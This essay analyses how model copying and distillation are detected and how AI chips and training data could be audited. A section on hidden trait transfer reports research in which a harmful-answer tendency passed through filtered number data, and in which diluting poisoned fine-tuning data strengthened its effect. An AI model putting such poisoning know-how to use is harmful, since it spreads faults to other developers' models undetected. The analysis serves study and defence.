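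The test uses 40 multiple-choice questions, selected from 3,000 exam questions, that the source model gets wrong. On each one, the source model must clearly prefer one wrong answer and tend to pick it even when the options change order, while an unrelated model must rarely pick it. The tester then gives the suspect model each question four times, with the options in different orders, and counts how many of the 160 answers match the source model's. In one example, a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B shared the original's choice on 39 of the 40 questions, while a separately trained Qwen model shared it on ten.

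Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, it detected 87.8 per cent of related ones. Ordinary changes in how a company runs a model, such as adding hidden instructions or letting it look things up, did little to reduce detection. In a separate test of these changes, Stemma detected 93.5 per cent at the same false-positive rate. The best of four rival methods detected 19.4 per cent in the main test, but much of that gap came from differences in how the models received their prompts. When every model received plain text, the best rival detected 81.6 per cent and Stemma 89.8 per cent.

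These figures come from tests in which nobody tried to evade detection. The questions come from a well-known public exam, so a developer could train a copied model to answer them differently. Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Their benchmark also counts a distilled model as a relative of the model that supplied its weights. Stemma would therefore link R1-Distill-Llama-8B to Llama, and its detection rate does not show whether it could also trace the model to R1.

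### Same weights or same reading?

*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared 32 public models using 250 unfinished texts, such as "The capital of Bhutan is". For each text, it listed the 20 next tokens to which each model assigned the highest probability. The similarity of two models' lists is the number of tokens they share divided by the number of distinct tokens across the two lists. Two lists of 20 that share ten tokens therefore have a similarity of 10/30, or 0.33. Wu and colleagues averaged this similarity over all the texts.

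| Relationship between the two models | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Trained on identical data, no shared weights | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned model and its original | 0.39 |
| Same family, different sizes | 0.38 |
| Same developer, next generation | 0.37 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 |

In the first row, models trained on the same text but sharing no weights resembled each other more than fine-tuned models resembled their originals, which makes copying harder to prove. Wu and colleagues also prove that no score calculated from outputs can distinguish copying from shared data if both can produce the same outputs.

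The signal also depends on how much a developer changes the model. A model whose weights were compressed to eight bits had a similarity of 0.92 with the uncompressed version. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights had a similarity of 0.81 with Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, but Llama had a similarity of only 0.29 with the version that DeepSeek trained further, not far above the average for unrelated models. For five of DeepSeek's distilled models, the method ranked the model that supplied the weights first among 33 candidates once and second four times. Wu and colleagues recommend TokenPrint for choosing which relationships to investigate, and do not set a threshold for declaring two models related.

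### Searching among many candidates

An investigator who doesn't know which model to suspect has to check many candidates. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, checking a model against 1,000 unrelated candidates would produce about ten false matches. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues therefore test all the candidates together in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026).

Their procedure measures how far each candidate's responses are from the suspect's over as many as 100,000 prompts. It then shuffles the distances among the candidates many times to see how close the nearest one would be by chance. If the real nearest candidate is closer than chance would explain, the procedure moves it into a "provenance set" and repeats the test on the rest. It stops when no remaining candidate stands out. Given enough prompts, and under the paper's assumptions,

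Pr(the set contains every true source) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the error rate that the investigator chooses. In a test with two true sources among 50 candidates and α at 5 per cent, the set contained both sources 96 per cent of the time and had 2.1 members on average.

This guarantee limits the chance of missing a true source but not the chance of accusing an innocent developer. A set containing all 50 candidates would satisfy it. The small sets in the experiments are encouraging, but the test assumes that unrelated candidates are all about equally distant from the suspect. *TokenPrint* gives a reason to doubt this, since an independent model trained on the same data could be unusually close.

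Qiu and colleagues also suggest using the test's p-value as a "non-infringement score", with a high value counting in a developer's favour. That seems unwise, because a high value means only that no candidate stood out, which would also happen if the investigator had not included the real source among the candidates.

### Cursor's Composer 2 and Moonshot's Kimi

In March 2026 one model's origin became known without any of these tests. Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, released a model called Composer 2 without saying that it started from another company's weights. A user soon found a model name in Cursor's software that pointed to Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot had published.

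Lee Robinson of Cursor then confirmed that Composer 2 had started from an open model. He said that about a quarter of the computation used to make it went into that base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said it was a mistake not to have mentioned Kimi from the start. Moonshot congratulated Cursor from its Kimi account and said that Cursor used the model as part of an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models.

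An admission that the other company confirms is stronger evidence than any similarity score. In this case it also settled whether Cursor had permission, which no test of the model could have done. If Robinson's estimate is right, Cursor's training used about three times as much computation as the original model's. European guidelines treat a company as the provider of a new model when its training uses one-third as much computation as the original's, so Cursor would be far above the threshold.

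It is hard to say whether the tests would have worked on Composer 2. Thakur and Khoury's test needs the model's weights, which Cursor has not published. Stemma needs only the model's answers, but its benchmark covered models with at most 14 billion weights, and most of them had probably changed much less from their source models than Composer 2 had.

### What could show distillation?

Distillation leaves weaker evidence, because the student may share no weights with its teacher and may resemble it for other reasons. Wu and colleagues compared 13 models with DeepSeek-V3, which they treated as the teacher of DeepSeek's distilled models. As a group, the distilled models did not stand out clearly from the others (p = 0.13). Two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on the likeliest next token for 86 per cent of the prompts, slightly more than any of the distilled models. Wu and colleagues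 could detect a trace of distillation when they compared a student with the model it started from. Llama agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 69 per cent of the prompts, and DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama agreed on 79 per cent.

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, use such comparisons more systematically. An auditor trains two groups of "shadow" models, one on the teacher's written-out reasoning and the other only on reference answers. The auditor then measures how well the suspect predicts the teacher's reasoning and checks which group it resembles. At a significance level of 2 per cent, the test identified every distilled suspect. But this preliminary study used one teacher and one kind of student. In a real dispute, the auditor might not know which model the suspect started from, and a company could refuse to reveal the probabilities needed to measure the model's predictions.

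The teacher's owner can make detection easier by marking its answers in advance. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) builds on a watermark in which a secret key sorts the possible next tokens into a green list and a red list, and the teacher slightly favours green ones. A student trained on the teacher's answers picks up a fainter version of the same preference. Suppose half of all tokens would be green by chance, and a fraction *g* of the student's *n* tokens are green. The strength of the evidence, in standard deviations, is

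*z* = 2(*g* − 0.5)√*n*.

If 51 per cent of the tokens are green, 10,000 tokens give *z* = 2, and a score of 2 or more would occur by chance about once in 44 tests. With 100,000 tokens, *z* is 6.3, and a score that high would occur by chance less than once in a billion tests. The calculation treats the tokens as independent, so real evidence would be somewhat weaker.

Watermarks cannot reveal training on answers that the company gave out before it started marking them. *Watermark Basins* (2026), which tests a suspect model using only its written answers, limits a negative result to the subject area of the test questions. A positive result shows that marked text reached the student's training data but not how it got there. The developer may have bought the answers from a broker or collected them from public web pages where users had posted them. For the same reason, a model's introducing itself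 as ChatGPT does not prove that it was distilled from ChatGPT.

### Anthropic's account of 16 million exchanges

The company that runs the teacher model can also find evidence in its own logs. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

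| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main evidence that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched MiniMax's public product plans |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods and coordinated timing; metadata that led to specific researchers |

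Anthropic watched the MiniMax campaign while it was under way. It says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful material for training a model to reason.

Anthropic's account is detailed and plausible, but its post describes the logs without publishing them. Attribution was also harder because resellers mix the traffic of many customers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and combined distillation with unrelated requests. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions and that other companies corroborated some of them. An independent examination of the logs would be valuable because Anthropic competes with the three laboratories and uses the post to argue for export controls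 on chips.

Even complete logs would show only that a laboratory collected answers. To prove distillation, an investigator would also need evidence that the laboratory trained on those answers, such as a watermark in the finished model or the laboratory's own training records.

None of the three Chinese labs that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. In July, *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології* (Сизов, 2026) reported that the accused companies, which by then included Alibaba, had still not replied. Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, called the fuss about distillation mistaken and counterproductive.

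Later that month Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to make Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts objected that the officials had given no proof and that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained K3 in 15 days, since Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July.

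Xian's reply is weaker than it looks. Anthropic first launched Fable 5 on 9 June, so the gap was about five weeks. Five weeks is still very short for training a leading model from scratch, but a developer can fine-tune a nearly finished model on collected answers much faster. The copyright objection concerns whether distillation is theft, not whether Moonshot did it.

In September the American cyber-defence agency issued an advisory accusing DeepSeek and Moonshot, among others, of "industrial-scale" distillation (Deccan Chronicle, *China Says US Accusations of AI Theft Are 'Groundless'*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said distillation was a common practice that American companies also use (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The ministry's second point defends distillation but does not address Anthropic's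 evidence of fraudulent accounts. OpenAI also accused Moonshot on 30 September (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). Accusations from two companies with separate logs are more persuasive than an accusation from one, though both companies compete with Moonshot.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A buyer or regulator cannot safely avoid these disputes by inspecting the training data directly. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) found that the model that wrote the data can matter even when the data contains nothing harmful.

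Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They used a program to remove anything that was not a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before. In a more worrying version, the teacher was a model that earlier training had made prone to harmful answers. Models fine-tuned on its numbers learned some of the same tendency, even after numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, had been removed.

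An inspector reading those lists would have found nothing about owls or harm. Cloud and colleagues also tried using language models to find the hidden traits in the data, but this did not work reliably. The teacher model's name would have been a much more useful warning. A developer also can't count on diluting data from a bad source. Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that adding clean data to harmful data does not necessarily weaken the harmful data's effect, whereas adding clean oil to a tank always lowers the share of the rest.

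The transfer mostly failed when the teacher and the student had started from different models. The same file of numbers could therefore be harmless to one developer's model and pass on a fault to another's. To judge the risk, a safety regulator would need to know which model generated the data and which model the developer trained on it.

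## Who would audit AI attestations, and with what powers?

A developer's training records would settle many disputes about where a model came from, and a data centre's inventory would show whether its chips were still there. But someone outside the company needs the right to examine both. Current proposals would give this job to a government agency, the chip seller, a paid auditor, or a technical operator with no stake in the trade.

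### The Bureau of Industry and Security

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is already the official inspector of exported American chips. Kessler (2026), the head of the bureau, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that its enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. The administration wants to more than double the number of these officials.

| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
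|---|---|---|
| Budget of the whole bureau | $235 million | $450 million |
| Budget of its enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions in the enforcement unit | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials stationed abroad | 25 | 65 |

The first row comes from Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, and the others from Kessler. GAO found that the bureau has no long-term plan for the staff it needs, which makes it hard to judge whether 669 is the right number.

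More staff would not fix everything. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined checks on goods that had already reached China or Hong Kong. BIS selected 642 of 9.3 million exports for these checks in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and one in 8,000 in the busiest year. Many of those exports were probably ordinary goods that did not need inspection, so this share is less alarming than it looks.

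The handling of the selected shipments is more worrying. The auditors found 99 checks still open, some after several years, including 23 that officers had never carried out. In 13 other cases the result was unsatisfactory, but staff had not put the Chinese companies on the bureau's watch list. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the bureau's software sends no reminders and supervisors have to open each record by hand. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations.

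Fines have grown much faster than staff. Kessler says they rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. Even if they do, fines are a poor measure of an inspector's work. The three penalties Kessler cites total $383 million and fell on Applied Materials, Cadence and Bosch, established companies that could pay. A smuggler's shell company may have no money to collect, so an agency that had to fund itself from fines would have a reason to leave smugglers alone.

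BIS takes no fee from the companies it inspects, but it belongs to a department that also promotes American exports. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* summarises a New York Times account of the inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singapore company. According to unnamed officials, Nvidia's general counsel cited Kessler's permission when contacting the investigators in August 2025. The Justice Department later asked for the case and took it over. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book", and no charges have been made public.

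Outsiders can rarely judge such disputes because export files are confidential. In November 2026, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in export law to publish information about Nvidia's and AMD's licences to sell AI chips to China (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). The power is useful, but it depends on a politician being willing to use it.

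### Nvidia as inspector

Nvidia would be a cheaper inspector than BIS because it already knows its chips' serial numbers and many of their first buyers. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, let chipmakers choose how to verify locations and required them to report any chip found in the wrong place, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025). The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, argues that company control would protect against government spying because companies would notify the government only after confirming a diversion.

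But the seller would then decide what counts as confirmed. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Epoch AI's count of diverted chips has since contradicted this. A New York Times investigation found that Nvidia repeatedly overlooked signs that its chips were reaching China, according to Raw Story's *Scathing new report on Trump-backed tech CEO dubbed 'massive national security scandal'* (2026).

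Nvidia could lose a customer each time it confirms that chips were diverted. Confirming a diversion could also create legal trouble for the company, because a seller's liability for later resale depends on what it knew, and the law does not require it to investigate as thoroughly as an outside inspector would. Governments in the Kimberley Process have a similar conflict of interest when they certify their own diamonds.

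### Auditors hired by importers

In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Onni Aarne and Grunewald propose that private firms inspect exported chips. BIS would accredit the firms, which might be accountants, testing companies or new specialists. It would also approve their audit plans and penalise firms that did not follow them. Importers would have to hire one of these firms, either as a condition of a licence or in exchange for not needing one. An inspector would visit the data centre, count the servers and examine a few at random.

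Aarne and Grunewald estimate that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if inspectors visited larger sites more often. These 840 inspections a year would cost roughly $3,000 each, or about $2.5 million in total, which is 0.005 per cent of the chips' purchase price. BIS makes only about 1,500 checks a year on all kinds of goods worldwide, and Aarne and Grunewald say it has one export control officer for the whole of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

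The number of visits needed depends on how many sites the chips occupy. Suppose a million chips are spread evenly over 140 sites and inspectors choose one at random for each of their 420 visits in six months. The chance that they visit a particular site at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/140)^420,

or 95 per cent. If the same chips are spread over 1,400 sites, the chance falls to 26 per cent. Small data centres would therefore be the obvious places from which to divert chips, much as small restaurants are the least-checked sources of waste oil.

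A more basic weakness is that the importer would choose and pay its own auditor. Factories in Gujarat did the same, and their auditors passed most of the chimneys that exceeded pollution limits. Aarne and Grunewald call their cost estimate an upper bound because auditors would compete to find cheaper methods, but auditors can also cut costs by skipping work. The threat of a BIS penalty would help only if someone re-checked the auditors' work.

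BIS could fix much of this by charging importers $2.50 per chip each year, using the proceeds to pay auditors, and assigning the auditors at random. Its own officers could then revisit a tenth of the sites, which would take 84 visits a year for every million chips. Aarne and Grunewald think 6 to 14 BIS employees could run their programme, although re-checks on this scale would probably require more. Their list of possible auditors includes chip manufacturers, which BIS should at least bar from auditing their own chips.

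Inspectors would also have to arrive without much warning. Avellar and Grunewald allow for unannounced visits, but their procedure asks the company to upload its inventory and a map of its server racks before the visit, and to name the people who will guide the inspectors. A company with missing chips could use that time to install replicas, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did. If companies had to keep these documents on file with BIS, inspectors could prepare for a visit without alerting the company.

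### A neutral operator

Checks based on a chip's response time don't require a site visit, but somebody has to run the landmark servers that time the replies. Avellar and Grunewald give this task to the chip manufacturers. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS do it, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET's arrangement is better, because a manufacturer that ran the servers could excuse slow replies from an important customer's chips.

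CSET would let each company choose its own method during a trial period, after which BIS could require the best one. This is sensible engineering, but companies would be checking themselves in the meantime. The neutral operator could report that a chip had stopped replying, but it would have no power to enter the building and find out why.

| Auditor | Who pays | Who chooses it | Warning before a check | Who receives the findings | Gain from the trade |
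|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Taxpayers | The law | Allegedly enough to prepare replicas in the Super Micro case | BIS | No fee, but its department promotes exports |
| Seller | The seller | The seller | None needed for response times | The seller, then BIS if it confirms a diversion | Profit from every sale |
| Accredited auditor | The importer | The importer, from BIS's list | Depends on the audit plan | BIS | Repeat business from the importer |
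| Certified operator | Not settled | BIS certifies it | None needed | BIS | None, if it is independent of chip companies |

Publication is the weakest point throughout the table. Auditors could publish how many chips they checked in each country and how many were missing, without revealing where any company keeps its chips. Researchers could then compare those numbers with trade statistics, as they did with Rwandan coltan.

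### What the EU AI Office may demand

For training data, the European Commission's AI Office has the broadest powers. The AI Act allows the Commission to demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer has complied. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model and appoint independent experts to help. It may request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can also order a developer to comply, and can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

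The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the maximum fine for failing to publish a data summary as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act, the same maximum applies to a developer that refuses access to a model or gives the Commission misleading information. A false answer to a formal request therefore carries a risk that a vague public summary has not carried so far.

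The Act's preamble narrows these powers considerably. Under it, the AI Office should monitor whether developers have met their copyright and disclosure duties, but without assessing the training data work by work. An author therefore cannot expect the AI Office to check whether a developer used her novel.

The AI Office can also check when and where a developer publishes its summary, and whether the summary is up to date, without seeing any secret data. A developer must publish the summary by the day it puts the model on the European market, on its own website and wherever else it distributes the model. If it trains the model further on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a major change. The AI Accountability Lab has done much of this checking from outside. It says finding the summaries was the hardest part, because developers follow no consistent practice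 in publishing them.

The AI Office has been enforcing the rules for only four months. It sent its first requests for information in August and is investigating whether developers have complied with the duty to publish summaries, according to the AI Accountability Lab, which cites Euractiv. Four months is short for a complicated case, but it should be enough time to ask the developers of the 46 models on the lab's missing list for their summaries.

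### Evidence that is worth stealing

An auditor who copies a developer's training data or weights holds some of its most valuable property, and nobody can reliably get that copy back. Inspecting a coltan mine doesn't create this risk, since the mine can't be copied. The few firms with enough expertise to audit a leading developer may also work for its competitors.

Developers have another reason to keep auditors out. If an auditor found pirated books in the training data, authors could ask a court for the auditor's report. That is a poor reason for a regulator to go without an audit, since the harm to the developer would come from the finding being true.

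Confidentiality agreements are the usual way to protect what auditors see. They work reasonably well for financial accounts, which lose much of their value within months. They are less suitable for a file that a competitor could use immediately, especially if the thief is a foreign intelligence service that no court can punish.

### An audit inside a sealed computer

A trusted execution environment offers a technical solution. It is a protected part of a computer that keeps a program and its data hidden even from the machine's owner. An audit of training data might work as follows:

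1. The developer and the auditor agree on a search program, and both inspect its code.
2. The protected environment loads the program, and the chip signs a statement containing the program's hash.
3. The developer checks the statement, then sends its encrypted training data and the key to decrypt it.
4. The auditor sends an encrypted list of books, which the developer cannot read.
5. The program compares the two and releases only the agreed result, such as the number of books it found.
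6. The environment signs the result together with a hash of the data, then erases everything else.

The auditor never sees the data, and the developer cannot tell which books the auditor is looking for. The number of searches would need a limit, because an auditor who could run unlimited searches could gradually reconstruct the data.

The Foundation for American Innovation describes a much simpler check of this kind, a prototype that confidentially verified the location of an Nvidia H100 using publicly available software. A small team of generalist engineers built it in a few weeks. This suggests that the basic tools may be inexpensive to build, but a data audit has to process trillions of tokens, while a location check needs only a short signed reply.

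The computing cost would depend on what the auditor wanted to check. Searching stored hashes for a book would be fairly cheap. Replaying 1 per cent of a $100 million training run would cost about $1 million, plus the cost of any slowdown from the protected environment. A leading developer could afford this once per model, but a regulator could not demand it for every small update.

Sealing the computer also does not ensure that the developer supplies the right data. A developer could submit a clean dataset and leave out the pirated one, so the hash in the signed result has to match a record made during training, such as the certificates that Liu and Sharma's recorder produces. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes another source of evidence, a record of the data going into and out of a group of AI chips. It does not address chips that the developer never declared.

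The machine's owner may also be able to break the seal by extracting the chip's keys, the same weakness that Tee and Happel see in location checks. The audit should therefore run on a computer that belongs to neither the developer nor the auditor. A neutral operator like the one CSET proposes for location checks would be a good choice to run that computer.

### Rewards for informants

Employees may already know about violations that an auditor would spend months looking for. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would let the Commerce Department pay informants between 10 and 30 per cent of any fines collected because of their information. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). A House committee approved its own version by 43 votes to 1 in April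 (FastDemocracy, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*).

If a tip led to a fine the size of Cadence's $95 million, the informant could receive between $9.5 million and $28.5 million. Foreigners could claim rewards too, which matters because most diversions take place abroad. Informants could report anonymously, although the department might require their names before paying them. The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. An employee whose company retaliated could sue for reinstatement and double back pay.

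The bill's reward formula has two weaknesses. It pays informants a share of the fines collected, so an informant who exposed a shell company with no money might get nothing, even if agents recovered thousands of chips. It also omits forfeited property, which the bill mentions among the programme's aims.

It also generally bars rewards for information that people learned while doing compliance work or internal audits. The rule is meant to stop people whose job is to report problems from holding them back to claim a reward. But compliance staff were the ones who became suspicious at Super Micro, and the rule could also cover employees of accredited export auditors. They could claim a reward if they reported the problem internally and then waited 120 days, but in the Super Micro case, servers worth $510 million allegedly reached China in about three weeks. Compliance staff could claim without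 waiting if they reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation, or that reporting was necessary to prevent serious financial harm. Shortening the waiting period would be simpler than relying on these exceptions.

The bill covers only export violations. The EU's AI Act legally protects people who report breaches of its rules, including false statements about training data, but offers them no reward.

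### Frauds that outsiders found

Journalists and researchers have exposed several problems that official checks missed or left unresolved. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported in November that at least two of Nvidia's Californian customers had Chinese owners. An address in California is therefore weak evidence of who controls the chips, though Chinese ownership does not prove that either company broke the law. In September, the research group C4ADS (2026) traced restricted chips to China through university purchases and shipments across Southeast Asia. It also mapped the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips and was already under American scrutiny.

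These investigators mostly used records that smugglers had to create to do business, such as company registrations and customs entries. Insiders also supplied evidence. For example, an employee of the Rwandan exporter Kanzamin confirmed that the company had bought coltan from Rubaya. In the AI industry, a user spotted the Kimi name in Cursor's software, and Anthropic used its own logs to accuse rivals of distillation. A rival's evidence needs more care than a user's because the rival may gain from the accusation, but the rival may also be the only other party with relevant records.

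Regulators can help these people cheaply by publishing more records. For example, a public register of accredited chip buyers and their ultimate owners would let journalists look for false entries without access to any data centre.

### Cost, leaks and small developers

Tech Policy Press argues that tracking chips would burden responsible American companies and do little to disrupt smugglers, who already hide their customers behind chains of resellers. Honest companies would indeed do most of the paperwork, but smuggled chips are usually first sold legitimately, so checking ordinary buyers is one of the few ways to notice that chips have gone missing.

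The direct cost also looks small. Private inspections and landmark servers together would cost at most $15 a year per chip, or 0.03 per cent of the chip's price, which is around $50,000 on Aarne and Grunewald's figures. Even a cost ten times higher would not be a convincing reason to reject the checks. Companies would have a stronger complaint if regulators treated every broken chip as a smuggled one.

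The risk of leaks is a more serious objection to auditing training data than to auditing chips, because a chip's location can be checked without revealing what it is computing. Until sealed audits have been tested more on large models, regulators could start with records that are less valuable to a thief, such as licences, invoices and hashes. They could then seek access to the data itself only when those records disagree.

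The main problem for small developers is the fixed cost of a private audit. A two-person company that fine-tunes a free model may not have $50,000 to spend on proving where its data came from. Honest disclosure itself does not require a large staff, since small open projects have earned some of the best grades for their European summaries.

Exempting small developers completely would repeat the mistake that biofuel schemes made with restaurants, because a large company could buy unchecked data from a small one. It would be better to require a short signed statement from every developer and audit a random sample of the small ones at no charge. Regulators could fund these audits with a fee on developers that exceed a computing threshold.
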